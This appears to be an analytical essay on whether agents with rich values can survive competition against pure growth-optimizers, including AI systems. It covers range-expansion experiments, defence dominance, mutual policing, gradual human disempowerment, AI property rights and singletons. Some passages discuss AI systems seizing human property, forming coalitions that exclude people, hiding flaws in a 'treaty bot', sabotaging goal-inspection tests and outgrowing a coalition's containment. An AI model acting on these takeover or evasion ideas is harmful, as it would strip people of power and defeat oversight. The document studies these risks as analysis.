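### Yeast at the frontier

Expansion can favour agents that bear a burden for others. In *Range expansion promotes cooperation in an experimental microbial metapopulation*, Datta, Korolev and colleagues (2013) studied cooperators and cheats like those in the earlier invertase experiments. According to Quanta Magazine's *On the Microbial Frontier, Cooperation Thrives* (2013), the team grew the strains in rows of tiny wells and moved some of the liquid into a new well each day. Cooperators became more common at the front and could outrun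 a wave of cheats invading from behind.

At the front, cells are sparse and there is little sugar, so the small amount that each cooperator keeps for itself matters more. According to Korolev's *The Fate of Cooperation during Range Expansions* (2013), cooperators must meet two conditions to escape the cheats. They must have the advantage when cells are sparse, and move into empty territory faster than cheats spread through territory that cooperators already hold. If cooperators advance three wells a week and cheats two, the stretch that cooperators hold alone grows by one well a week. In a row of 30 wells, the cooperators reach the end after ten weeks, and the cheats catch up with them there five weeks later.

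Quanta Magazine reports that cooperators spread faster than cheats when conditions were benign but not when they were harsh. Michael Desai, who led a second yeast experiment, told the magazine that cooperation can die out once expansion stops. In nature, fires and other disturbances may keep reopening territory. Space settlers who had filled the reachable universe would have no new territory to expand into.

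*Spatial population expansion promotes the evolution of cooperation* (Van Dyken, Müller and colleagues, 2013) describes Desai's experiment, which relied more on luck. The team put a drop of mixed yeast on an empty dish, and a few cells happened to found each part of the spreading edge. Where the founders were cooperators, their descendants fed one another and advanced faster. An experiment in 2007 had already shown how strongly a frontier magnifies chance, when two strains that grew equally fast began as an even mixture but separated into large single-colour wedges as the colony spread. In the same way, a small group that happened to lead could fill a large region, whether its members were value-rich agents or optimizers.

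Expansion does not always protect cooperators. In *The collapse of cooperation during range expansion of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, Luo, Lu and colleagues put cooperatively swarming bacteria through repeated cycles of expansion. Cheats invaded on solid surfaces but not in well-mixed liquid, the opposite of what most biologists would have expected.

Evidence from larger organisms is mostly about how fast they spread. *Eco-evolutionary feedback during range expansions* (Korolev, Datta and Gore, 2014) cites Australia's cane toads, whose invasion accelerated as they evolved to disperse faster. Among French-Canadian settlers, women at the frontier had 15% more children than other women, probably because land was easier to get and they married about a year earlier. Jeff Gore told Quanta Magazine that he knew of no evidence that such expansions had made people more cooperative.

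On the frontier too, only values that return some of the resources they use, as invertase does for yeast, would get this help. Trust among settlers might qualify if it helped them build probes together, but a concert hall would not, because it wouldn't speed up the next launch.

### Can settlers hold what they reach?

Waiting to spend until the race is over works only if the winners can keep their territory. *Defence dominance* is a state of technology in which holding resources costs much less than taking them. Suppose that an attacker must spend *k* units to overcome each unit a settler has put into defence. If the settler puts a fraction *d* of a star system's resources into defence, an attack costs *kd* and captures at most 1 − *d*. It loses money if

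*d* > 1/(1 + *k*).

With a *k* of 99, the settler is safe once it has converted just over 1% of what it owns into weapons, and it can devote the rest to good lives. With a *k* of 1, it needs to convert just over half, and with a *k* of a quarter, over 80%. In both of those cases, every holder must turn most of what it owns into weapons, even if it would rather use it for something else.

An optimizer with no better use for its energy might attack even at a loss. If ten neighbours, each with as many resources as the settler, pooled everything to attack it, the settler would need *kd* to exceed 10. With a *k* of 99, it would have to devote about 10% of its resources to defence, and with a *k* below 10, even all of its resources would not be enough. A few value-rich systems among many optimizers would therefore need a larger defensive advantage than against a single rival.

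Distance is the main reason to expect defenders to have an advantage. An invader has to send its forces across light-years and slow them down at the other end, while the defender already has a whole star system's resources. For this reason, Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed colony can repel invaders. Sandberg also treats claimed resources as secure, because a settler who is about to lose could destroy them. If an invader uses 10 units of resources to capture a system worth 100, the settler can turn the invader's gain of 90 into a loss of 10 by destroying everything in the system.

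The threat of scorched earth is more believable from some settlers than others. A machine that values only resources loses nothing extra by destroying a system it can no longer keep. A settler whose system is home to ten billion people might prefer to surrender, if the conqueror would let those people live. The threat also does not deter an attacker who wants the system destroyed. Hanson grants that long-range weapons might ruin a colony using few resources, without capturing it, and an optimizer might use them to remove a rival.

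Targets that can't dodge would be especially hard to protect. A weapon fired from a light-year away is aimed using information that is a year old, and it takes at least another year to arrive. In those two years, a ship that kept accelerating at a ten-thousandth of Earth's gravity would move further than the distance from the Sun to Saturn, so an attacker could hardly guess where to aim. But the most efficient way to use a star may be to surround it with enormous, thin collectors, which can't move out of the way. Settlers might have to use smaller, less efficient structures instead, sacrificing some output for defence.

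In an online debate about whether good values can compete, one participant estimated an approximately 80% chance that space combat favours defence. By that estimate, leaving pure optimizers unrestrained would lose about 20% of the future's value on average, because they would take or ruin most of it if combat didn't favour defence. Others were surprised by this confidence. The estimate rests on general reasoning about distance, and nobody knows what weapons a civilization millions of years old could build. It also covers only what happens after settlers have claimed their territory, so it doesn't count whatever value-rich agents lose in the race to claim it.

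Defences that take few resources would not help against a weapon that spreads by itself. The same participant worried that an attacker might make stars explode, collapse them into black holes or trigger *vacuum decay*. Physicists don't know whether empty space is in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, an extreme enough event might tip a small region into a lower state, and the change would spread at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. The participant guessed there was about a 40% chance that an advanced civilization could cause this.

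Another participant saw a contradiction in expecting both defence dominance and vacuum decay. The reply was that vacuum decay differs from conquest because it gives nobody any resources. A pure optimizer would usually have no reason to start it, since the decay would end the optimizer's growth. But among enough agents, one might have a reason to. For example, an agent that wanted to use its resources quickly could start the decay deep inside its own territory. The outer parts would then last only a short time, making them less attractive to rivals with slower plans. An agent with a tiny share of the universe could also threaten everyone else with vacuum decay.

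Sandberg expects the expansion of the universe to cut clusters of galaxies off from one another within about 100 billion years, which would give some protection even from this. Until then, safety would depend on stopping every agent that could start the decay, wherever it was.

Settlers would have to agree on ground rules early. Hanson argues that while the region around Earth is still growing and inventing quickly, later and richer expeditions can overrun anyone who breaks the rules. Once that growth slows, threats and rewards from the centre no longer reach the frontier. Sandberg adds that bad ground rules, or none, could lead to huge waste even if settlers used few resources on the journey. The same energy could support much more computation in the distant future, when the universe will be far colder. He estimates that settlers who used their resources too early could get 10³⁰ times less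 computation from them.

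## Can agents police one another without a central enforcer?

Settlers beyond the reach of any central authority could still maintain ground rules by enforcing them on one another. How hard this would be depends partly on whether their rivals dislike being in a race.

### Wasteful races and conflicts of value

Suppose two civilizations are dividing 100 galaxies. If both travel slowly, each ends up with 50. If both race, each still reaches 50 but burns 20 for speed, which leaves 30. If only one races, it reaches 80 and has 60 left, while the slow one gets 20. A civilization that wants music and one that wants paperclips would both rather have 50 galaxies than 30, so both would welcome an agreement to travel slowly. But each would be tempted to break it, because racing alone would leave it with 60. Better ways to monitor each other and make binding promises would help them both.

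A pure optimizer agrees only to what raises its own growth. Value-rich agents can't get it to slow down by promising to slow down too, and holding back to set an example only leaves it more territory. They have to ensure that it grows more slowly if it breaks the rules than if it keeps them, or contain it by force.

### How repeated dealings support restraint

Threats can keep agents in line when they deal with each other again and again. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, let T be the payoff for cheating a partner who cooperates, R each partner's payoff when both cooperate, and P their payoff when both cheat. The discount factor, δ, here reflects both an agent's patience and the chance that there will be a next round. If a single betrayal ends cooperation for good, cooperating is at least as good as cheating when

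R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The payoffs used earlier for friends and allies (T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1) again give a threshold of 0.5.

A pure optimizer values future growth as much as present growth, so its discount factor δ is close to 1 as long as its partners will still be there to punish it. That makes it easier to deter than an agent that strongly prefers rewards now. But it cooperates only while it expects more growth from cooperating than from defecting, and several things can change that.

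If cheating stays hidden for *k* rounds, the cheat collects T in each of them, and δ*ᵏ* must be at least 0.5. If *k* is 10, δ must be at least 0.93. Punishment also deters an agent less as it outgrows its partners. If the Grants grew large enough to earn 2 a round without the Moores' cooperation, instead of 1, δ would have to be at least 2/3. If they earned 3, no δ would be high enough.

The race for galaxies fits this scheme badly, because the same 100 galaxies are divided only once. An agreement would be more stable if the civilizations claimed a few galaxies at a time and each could see what the other had done before they claimed the next few.

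### Who does the punishing?

In a large group, the same two agents may rarely meet. Suppose a bakery trades with a different one of 100 partners each week and has a weekly δ of 0.99. It won't see the same partner again for 100 weeks, and 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37, so a threat from that partner alone is too weak to deter cheating. If the other 99 also refuse to deal with a known cheat, the punishment starts the following week, and a δ of 0.99 is more than enough.

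But refusing to deal with a cheat means giving up profitable trade. Suppose this costs each bakery $1,000 a year and the boycott works as long as 80 bakeries join. If 90 have joined, one more makes no difference, so the Grants save $1,000 by staying out. If enough others do the same, the boycott collapses. Agents who keep policing out of a sense of duty grow more slowly than those who leave it to others.

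Some human communities have policed themselves for centuries without a central enforcer. *Governing the Commons* (1990), by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, describes many of them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined violators and kept half the money as an incentive to enforce the rule. In some Spanish irrigation districts, farmers took turns drawing water, and whoever was next waited at the canal and could see if a neighbour took too long. In the systems that lasted, punishments usually started small and grew with repeated offences.

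These villagers lived side by side for generations, needed one another's help and had herds and fields of broadly similar size. Ostrom also described communities that failed to restrain themselves, so the successes show only that mutual policing can work under good conditions.

Strangers need some way to agree on what deserves punishment. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Barry Weingast, a political scientist, modelled this in 2012 with one seller and two buyers. Suppose a miller earns $1,000 a month from each of two families and can make an extra $1,500 by selling one of them bad flour. If only that family stops buying for a month, the miller comes out $500 ahead. If both stop, the miller loses $500. Each family will join a boycott only if it expects the other to join, and they may disagree about how bad the flour must be for selling it to count as cheating. In Hadfield and Weingast's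 model, a public body with no police can solve this problem just by declaring which acts are wrong, because each buyer can then predict when the other will join a boycott.

People in medieval Iceland policed one another largely without a central enforcer for about three centuries. Courts gave judgments, but no government carried them out, so the winners had to enforce them with the help of relatives and allies. In the thirteenth century a few families gathered most of the power, fought one another, and then submitted to the king of Norway.

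In the model, the Grants will join a boycott on the Moores' behalf, whether or not the families like each other, because they may need the Moores next time. But if the Moores are left with a single oven, the miller will hardly notice whether they stay away, so the Grants have much less reason to help them.

### Would machines find it easier?

Millidge lists several conditions under which cooperation evolves, and AI could strengthen or weaken each of them. One is that agents have roughly equal power. Millidge points out that an agent stronger than any other can still be weaker than all the others combined. If one agent holds 20% of all power and 80 others hold 1% each, it can beat any one of them, but together they have four times its power. Millidge therefore thinks a paperclip maximizer that appeared among many AI systems with other goals would face a coalition against it. But a system that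 could quickly turn new chips into copies of itself might become stronger than all the others combined before they formed a coalition.

Reputation could work better among machines than among people. Machines could keep a record of every dealing, while people forget who wronged them decades ago. Machines also don't grow old, so they have no final years in which to cheat without consequences. But a reputation is useful only if the agent it belongs to lasts. A machine that can copy itself, rewrite its goals or start again under a new name may leave its bad record behind.

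Machines might also communicate by passing their internal states directly to one another instead of using words, which would speed up both agreements and conspiracies. The machines with the fastest channels could form a coalition that excluded people and slower machines. One commenter on Millidge's talk accepted that people of similar power had learned to cooperate, but found their treatment of other species much less encouraging.

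Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, doubts that machines will be able to inspect one another well enough to rule out secret cheating. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that neural networks, the systems behind today's AI, are opaque even to themselves, and that showing a rival your inner workings can reveal your weaknesses. The parties to an agreement might instead jointly design a *treaty bot*, an AI system that enforces the agreement. But one side could hide a flaw in the design that a less capable side might not be able to find.

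Two machines could also merge. A commenter on the talk described a mind that cares about paperclips absorbing a smaller one that cares about staples and has a hundredth of the bargaining power. The merged mind would care 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples, and both original minds might do better than they would by fighting.

The terms of such a merger affect whether the smaller party gets what it wants. If the new mind divides its steel 99 to 1 between paperclips and staples, the smaller party gets its staples. If it maximizes a total in which each paperclip counts 99 times as much as a staple, it will make only paperclips, as long as the two use the same amount of steel. A value-rich agent that merged with a pure optimizer would face the same risk. It would need a guaranteed share of resources for music, and some assurance that the merged mind wouldn't later remove that share.

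Gains from trade are another of Millidge's conditions, but people may eventually have little to offer machines. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an article by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, proposes letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. It treats these basic rights as the foundation for any further law of advanced AI. Salib and Goldstein hope that many small, profitable exchanges would make peace worth more than violence to both sides. According to Assadi, this depends on AI systems wanting to hire people. If they don't, people would have to rely on what they already own.

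### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people largely because they needed people to function. In the United States, labour has received around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines filled all these roles, institutions would have much less reason to look after people.

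Competition could bring this about without anyone planning it. Firms that insisted on human managers would lose business to firms that didn't, and states that kept human officials and soldiers would fall behind their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to *rentier states*, which live on oil revenue or similar income rather than taxes and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer while their influence shrinks, as happened to the Moores in the original bakery arithmetic. In absolute disempowerment, machines bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

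The usual remedies could make the problem worse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if a state taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, citizens would depend more than ever on a state that no longer depended on them. Giving citizens more control over the state would make its policies more exposed to a culture that machines increasingly shaped.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios such as Kulveit and colleagues', points out that they assume uninterrupted technical progress. A long pause would give institutions time to adapt, but competition would give each firm and state a reason to end it.

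### Is owners' self-interest enough?

A common reply is that people who own companies and computing power don't want to lose them. Each shareholder will vote for arrangements that protect shareholders, and an AI system that faithfully serves its owner will help its owner keep control. If AI systems are reliable, the argument goes, people could hold on to power without coordinating.

A contest between two teams of people and AI systems illustrates the disagreement. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B does the same but insists that its people stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, Team A seems likely to win, but its people may no longer be in charge.

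Defenders of owners' self-interest answer that Team B's AI can do almost everything Team A's does while leaving the final use of the resources to people. The people need to stay alive, but feeding everyone on Earth takes only about 1% of the world's output, and that share shrinks as the economy grows. These defenders also see no reason why only one team should survive.

Team B does worse if nobody yet knows how to build a faithful AI. Suppose it stops for a month to work on the problem and has a 50% chance of solving it. Team B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. After the delay, it wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time. The chance that Team B wins and its people keep control is then 1/6, compared with 1/2 if faithful AI were already available.

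That is a large loss, but it happens once. The argument for gradual disempowerment is stronger if Team B's losses recur, for instance because it has to check every new generation of AI systems. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the losses would happen once or continue indefinitely.

Self-interest also protects only people with assets. A person with no shares gains little from an AI that faithfully serves a shareholder, and most people could end up depending on a handful of owners. States could then compete in the same way, and one that paid its citizens a generous income might lose ground to one that put the money into growth.

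### How ownership can leak away

Owners can lose their share even if nobody steals from them. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Millidge, 2024) compares them to Europe's landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and much of the political power. It attributes the aristocrats' decline partly to new kinds of capital, such as factories and railways. They could have sold their land and invested in everything, but much of the growth was in young businesses that outsiders couldn't easily buy into. Many of those businesses started small and reinvested their own profits, so they needed little outside money.

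If each economic generation creates so much wealth that the old stock hardly matters, and existing owners capture 99% of the new wealth, newcomers dilute the original owners' share by 1% every generation. That share halves after 69 generations. Millidge thinks incumbents have in practice captured less than half of new wealth. If they captured exactly half, the original owners would hold less than 1% after seven generations. Faster growth shortens each generation, which speeds up the dilution.

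This calculation assumes that wealth moves in only one direction. If 1% of human wealth passed to machines in each generation and 1% of machine wealth passed back, each side would eventually hold half. The aristocrats' grandchildren could marry industrialists or become industrialists themselves. People would need a similar way to regain capital from AI systems, through taxes, gifts or successful new investments.

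Owners may lose control before they lose ownership. Managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and the gap would be much wider if the managers were machines that thought faster than people. Millidge expects people's political power to outlast their economic power. But a commenter on *Give AIs a stake in the future* found few or no historical cases of a group keeping its political power after losing all its economic power.

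### Would machines respect property for fear of being next?

Everything said so far about owners assumes that machines obey the law. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a survey of ways to share the gains from AI, warns that capable systems might ignore property rights and seize all physical capital. It assumes for the rest of its analysis that this doesn't happen, because taxes and basic incomes would be irrelevant if it did.

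Hanson has long been more hopeful. *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees need their neighbours to respect their property, but not to share their values or want their labour. Hanson thinks people would be reasonably safe if the law that kept peace among the robots also kept peace between robots and people.

Assadi uses Alaska to explain why robots might want a common law. The property there is worth about $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could change the constitution, take it and win any war that followed. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because a seizure would make everyone else wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose what they own stop working and investing. Assadi cites Soviet Russia after 1917, where the government seized most land and factories and industrial output fell by 80%. Russia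 was also fighting a civil war, so seizure explains only part of the fall.

In episode *48* of the podcast AXRP (2026), host Daniel Filan objected that machines could take everything from people, who produced nothing, and leave productive machines alone. Assadi replied that newer machines would make today's productive ones obsolete. Those older machines would then have savings but no longer be useful, just like people, so they wouldn't want a rule that let others rob the useless. If upgrades could keep every machine useful, Assadi added, perhaps they could keep people useful too. Filan thought machines would be much easier to upgrade.

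The risk needed to deter machines from seizing people's wealth depends on how much people own. If people hold 1% of all wealth and the machines divide it among themselves, each machine becomes about 1% richer. A machine that cares only about its expected wealth should refuse if the seizure raises its chance of losing everything by more than one percentage point. If people own half of all wealth, seizing it doubles what each machine has, and only a 50% risk of ruin would deter it. So the argument is strongest when people own a small share of wealth. While they still own a great deal, they would have to rely more on their own strength and on machines' need for them.

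The argument applies to a pure optimizer as well as to a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, because both lose if someone seizes their capital. It doesn't require either to care about people, which is an advantage over most other protections for value-rich agents.

Assadi accepts that mutual policing would fail in some cases. A single machine stronger than everyone else would have no one to fear, and machines that coordinated perfectly wouldn't need property to keep the peace among themselves. Assadi considers both unlikely, and puts the chance of a runaway improvement in software at 5–10%. Machines might also treat people as a natural exception to property rights, just as people take land from animals without worrying that their own property is less secure. Assadi replies that people and machines, unlike animals, can negotiate.

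History suggests that this reply isn't always enough. The United States made treaties with the Cherokees, who had taken up modern farming, and then forced them off their land. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes became less willing to negotiate and the wars that followed were costly. But the Cherokees still lost their land, and other Americans' property remained secure. In Tasmania, British settlers destroyed a society that had no common authority to make a treaty with. Assadi concludes that people would be safest if many kinds of AI grew up gradually inside human institutions, and in most danger if they suddenly faced a separate and much stronger machine society.

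A narrow law can also take property without alarming anyone else. Suppose the Moores' wheat field earns them $2,000 a year and a machine would pay $50,000 a year to rent the land. A 10% tax on the rental value of all land would cost the Moores $5,000 a year, more than the field earns them. Every owner would pay the same rate, and a machine that used its land well could easily afford it. The Moores could rent out the field and live on what remained after tax, but they could no longer farm it. If machines were most of the voters, they could raise the rate.

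### When a coalition can contain an optimizer

Value-rich agents who don't want to depend on machines' respect for property can try to hold an optimizer back together. Suppose that the optimizer's power grows one percentage point a year faster than that of everyone else combined, and that the others can force it to obey while they have at least three times its power. They lose this ability once it holds a quarter of the total. The time they have depends on when they notice the problem:

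| Optimizer's share when noticed | Time left if the gap is 1 point a year | Time left if the gap is 50 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 350 years | 7 years |
| 10% | 110 years | 2.2 years |
| 20% | 29 years | 7 months |

Early detection matters most when machines grow quickly, because a coalition needs time to agree on what it has seen and how to respond. Settlers light-years apart might not hear about the problem until it was too late to act.

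The coalition can tax the optimizer instead of destroying it. If the Moores and the Grants have equal capital and grow at 4% and 5% a year, an annual levy of 0.5% on the Grants' capital, paid to the Moores, lets both grow at 4.5%. The Grants will pay as long as refusing would slow them by more than half a percentage point. The levy would have to cover every optimizer, or those that escaped it would replace the Grants as the fastest growers.

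The coalition's majority also has to last. An optimizer with 30% of all power could invite members who hold another 21% to join it against the rest. If they won and divided everything in proportion to their power, the defectors would almost double their holdings, from 21% to 41%. But the optimizer would then have 59% and could turn on them next. Members who foresee this have reason to stay in the coalition, unless the optimizer can bind itself to keep its promise to share.

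Under defence dominance, each member of the coalition can protect itself with few resources, and together the members can keep the optimizer out of their territory. But the optimizer can defend itself just as easily, which makes it hard to punish. If overcoming one unit of defence takes 99 units of attack, the coalition can defeat an optimizer that puts everything into defence only while the optimizer holds less than 1% of all power. Refusing to trade with it may then be the only available punishment, and that works only if the optimizer needs something the members have. Without defence dominance, members might have to spend so much on arms that they had little left for the things they wanted to protect.

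A coalition that monitors everyone and collects a levy might become a single central power. If it stays loose, it protects value-rich agents only while they are strong enough to make others comply. When the Grants hold 90% of all capital, a levy of 0.1% lets the Moores keep pace, because a small fraction of the Grants' wealth is a much larger fraction of the Moores'. But the Moores, with a ninth of the Grants' wealth, can no longer force them to pay. Policing by value-rich agents alone therefore doesn't meet the invasion criterion. To recover from very small numbers, as the criterion requires, value-rich agents would need optimizers to enforce the rules for their own reasons.

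## Is a singleton required, and what would it risk?

A power that stood above all the competitors could protect value-rich agents however rare they became, without waiting for optimizers to see an advantage in it. Bostrom argues that in some circumstances only a singleton would be strong enough. The argument has three premises:

1. If nobody intervenes, selection will remove what we value.
2. Preventing this requires changing what selection rewards.
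3. No power smaller than a singleton can make that change.

If all three hold, only a singleton can prevent the loss. Bostrom doesn't claim that they hold. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, he argues that a globally coordinated policy would be the only remedy under certain conditions, and in the note on singletons he writes that some coordination problems "may be unsolvable" among many independent powers. A singleton wouldn't necessarily use its power well. A pure optimizer that conquered the world would be a singleton, and it would complete the loss that began under selection.

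A simple rule can change what selection rewards, but it works only if it covers everywhere competitors could go. Suppose the town requires every bakery to spend a fifth of its return on music. Both families then grow at 4% a year, and the Moores stop falling behind. But the Grants can move to the next town, grow at 5% there, and come back in a century with more than two and a half times as much capital as the Moores.

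### Testing the premises

The first premise combines a forecast about competition with a judgement about value. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an *evolutionary future* as one that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, whether or not it turns out badly. Farming is the main historical example. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land, so their numbers grew and they won the fights over territory. Yet farmers went on singing, playing and making friends, so thousands of years of competition made life harder without removing what people valued in it.

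Competition between countries today often looks weak. Many restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and more of it could make them richer. Assadi doubts that competition will stay weak. Incomes are far above what people need to survive, but population growth could bring them down to that level once economies reach their limits. Technology has also changed so fast that selection has had little time to favour the institutions that suit any one stage, but it will have enough time if technology stops improving.

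Bostrom worries mostly about digital minds. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group summary of part of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), competition for wages might strip such minds of consciousness, leaving an advanced civilization with nobody in it to benefit.

The second premise fails if value-rich agents can ignore the competition. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean kept their way of life while farmers took over most of the good land on the continents. Farmers would have had the same advantages on the islands, but they couldn't get there until navigation improved, which ended the islanders' protection. Assadi treats this isolation as a strong defensive advantage, and defence dominance in space could have the same effect.

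Assadi challenges the third premise by pointing out that independent powers sometimes restrain themselves together. Governments agreed to limit CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, without a world government to force them. Countries might be more likely to keep such treaties if each deposited a large sum that it would lose by cheating. But countries gave up little by limiting CFCs, because industry found substitutes, while a country that renounced the fastest available way to grow would give up much more.

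Assadi combines these possibilities into a minimum estimate. If world government, strong coordination among independent powers and strong defence are the only ways to escape competitive pressure, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither).

Someone who gives each way of escape a 50% chance must put the chance of an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more. To get it below 1%, they would have to give each about 79%. The true figure could be higher, because a world government might fail to control competition or might collapse. Assadi notes that even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time Earth can support life.

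### How much the word "singleton" covers

Suppose every baker in the world refuses to trade with anyone who breaks the music rule, and the boycott works without police. Opponents of central power would count this as a success, but Bostrom could call it a singleton, because his definition includes a self-enforcing code that coordinates behaviour worldwide. According to the EA Forum's entry on the term, humanity is a singleton if it behaves "roughly like a coherent agent".

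On a broad reading of "singleton", the third premise is nearly true by definition, since almost any arrangement that controlled selection everywhere would count as one. If the word means one body with its own police, the premise is a much stronger claim, and successful treaties are evidence against it. So two people can disagree about whether the world needs a singleton while agreeing on which arrangements would work.

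Some cases are hard to classify even with a narrower term. The sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate force in its territory. Assadi isn't sure whether, by this definition, the United States was one state or many between 1781 and 1789, when it was a loose confederation. A world confederation would raise the same doubt.

Under defence dominance, settlers are safe behind their own defences and don't have to agree on anything or act together. Value-rich agents could therefore survive among them without a singleton, even in the broad sense of the term.

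Because the term is broad, some objections apply to only some singletons. In a 1998 mailing list message, Bostrom gave the example of a singleton whose goal is to let people pursue their own goals without coercion. Someone who objects only to tyranny could accept this singleton, but someone who fears putting everything under one authority would still object, because the authority's goal could change.

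### From no limits to full central rule

Between unlimited competition and a world ruler there are several weaker arrangements:

| Arrangement | What it must detect | Power it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | Nothing | None | Optimizers outgrow everyone who has no other protection |
| Mutual defence | Attacks and preparations for them | Enough to make attacking any member unprofitable | Members leave the fighting to others, or new weapons favour attackers |
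| A ban on creating pure optimizers | The goals of new agents, wherever people or machines create them | Enough to stop an optimizer while it is small | One escapes notice, or existing agents gradually become optimizers |
| Worldwide limits on growth or arms | Factories, weapons, copying and space launches | Enough to defeat the largest violator | A secret violator gains a lead over everyone who obeys |
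| Full central rule | Any threat to the ruler, including from its own staff | More than all possible opponents combined | The ruler turns bad and nobody can remove it |

The ban on creating pure optimizers interferes least with everyone else. In *Consciousness and Competition*, an interview on the ForeCast podcast, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says people might be able to agree on such a ban before any optimizer has much power. The host suggests that if an optimizer refused to cooperate, everyone else could form a coalition to contain it, much as states try to contain North Korea.

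Inspecting goals would be difficult, however. Suppose a trillion new AI systems appear each year, one in a million is a pure optimizer, and a test catches every optimizer but wrongly flags one ordinary system in a thousand. Each year the test would stop a million optimizers and a billion harmless systems. An optimizer could also sabotage the test by helping to design it. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest whose entrants wrote innocent-looking code that would corrupt a nuclear inspection. The winning program could make a detector accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead.

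A ban must also last. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2007) conjectures that if scientific and technological development doesn't effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology makes possible. A ban on using such a capability could still hold, but it would need enforcement for as long as the capability existed. To have a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years, the ban could have at most about a 1 in 95,000 chance of failing in any given year.

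Somebody would have to decide which agents the ban covered, and a government could use a vague ban against any ambitious rival. Carlsmith says in the interview that he has come to dislike the word "locust" because agents differ in how much they value power for its own sake, and the word makes all of them sound like pests.

Limits on growth avoid the problem of reading agents' goals, but they restrict far more people. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, readers discussed digital people who could copy themselves so often that everyone became poor. One reader thought that preventing this would take strictly enforced limits on reproduction, and so most likely a singleton. Another proposed treating a person and all their copies as one unit, with one vote and one guaranteed income, so that making copies would dilute only that unit's income.

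The proposal stops a lineage from gaining votes or income by multiplying, but it needs somebody to protect the less efficient units from the rest. Its author assumed a monopoly of power that would protect them, and another comment pointed out that such a monopoly brings back the singleton. The proposal also protects shares of wealth better than it protects living standards. If 999 people never copied themselves and one person made a million copies, about 99.9% of the population would share a thousandth of the guaranteed income.

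### What starfish do for a rocky shore

A check from above can preserve variety without anyone intending it. In 1963 the ecologist Robert Paine began removing a large predatory starfish, *Pisaster ochraceus*, from a short stretch of rocky shore in Washington State, while leaving it in place nearby. Barnacles soon covered most of the bare rock, then mussels began to crowd them out, and the number of species Paine tracked there fell from 15 to eight. Where the starfish remained, it kept eating the species that would otherwise have taken all the space, an effect ecologists call *keystone predation*.

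The effect depends on how much damage the predator does. On the crowded street with an overlap of 0.9, the Grants drove out the Moores. Suppose both families can grow at 5% a year when they have plenty of room, and thieves now put a fixed share of the Grants' ovens out of action every year. If that share is below about 0.56%, the Moores still disappear. Between 0.56% and 1.4%, both families persist. Above 1.4%, the Moores drive out the Grants. If the thieves always robbed the larger business instead, they would leave the Grants alone once the Grants had the smaller one, so heavy theft would be less likely to destroy them.

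The starfish is weak evidence for a singleton, though, because many starfish hunt along the same shore with no leader, and their numbers rise and fall with those of their prey. Starfish also preserve species rather than values, so an equivalent check on AI systems might preserve several kinds of pure optimizer and no value-rich agents. Optimizers could also try to bribe a government or persuade it to target something else, which mussels can't do to a starfish.

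Keystone predation can also fail. A wasting disease that began to spread in 2013 killed large numbers of starfish along the Pacific coast. A bare stretch of shore can recover as larvae drift in from elsewhere, but if a single ruler of the whole world failed, there would be nothing outside its domain to help the world recover.

### Getting the wrong ruler

Bostrom warns that if a singleton goes wrong, everyone is affected. This doesn't by itself make the average outcome worse. If ten equally large states each have a 20% chance of turning bad, two will on average. A singleton with the same 20% chance puts the same number of people under bad government on average, but in any given case it would be either everyone or no one.

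A singleton's mistakes would be harder to correct than those of one state among many. Bostrom points out that when a state ruins its economy, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and their success can inspire reform. None of this can happen if there is only one state. Surveillance and control over people's minds might also let a bad singleton last for ever. But in a divided world, a bad state can conquer the good ones, and a good singleton would prevent that.

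The case for a singleton depends on how likely it is to be a good one, and people who favour central control tend to imagine a ruler they would like. Suppose unlimited competition would preserve 30% of the value of the best possible future, a good singleton 90% and a bad one none. Creating a singleton is then worthwhile on average only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being good. If a bad singleton would cause enough suffering to count as −90%, the chance must exceed two in three. If defence dominance is likely, so that unlimited competition would preserve 80% on average, the chance must exceed 89% even if a bad singleton would have zero value rather than negative value.

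A singleton might come about by agreement or by conquest. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration could take some country from 15% to 95%. If that country's economy grew by the same factor as Britain's did relative to the rest of the world, its share would reach about 75%, but that might be enough to subdue the rest. A ruler that won this way would be a product of the competition it was supposed to end, so it might care about growth more than most. Rivals who saw the conquest coming would also have a reason to attack first.

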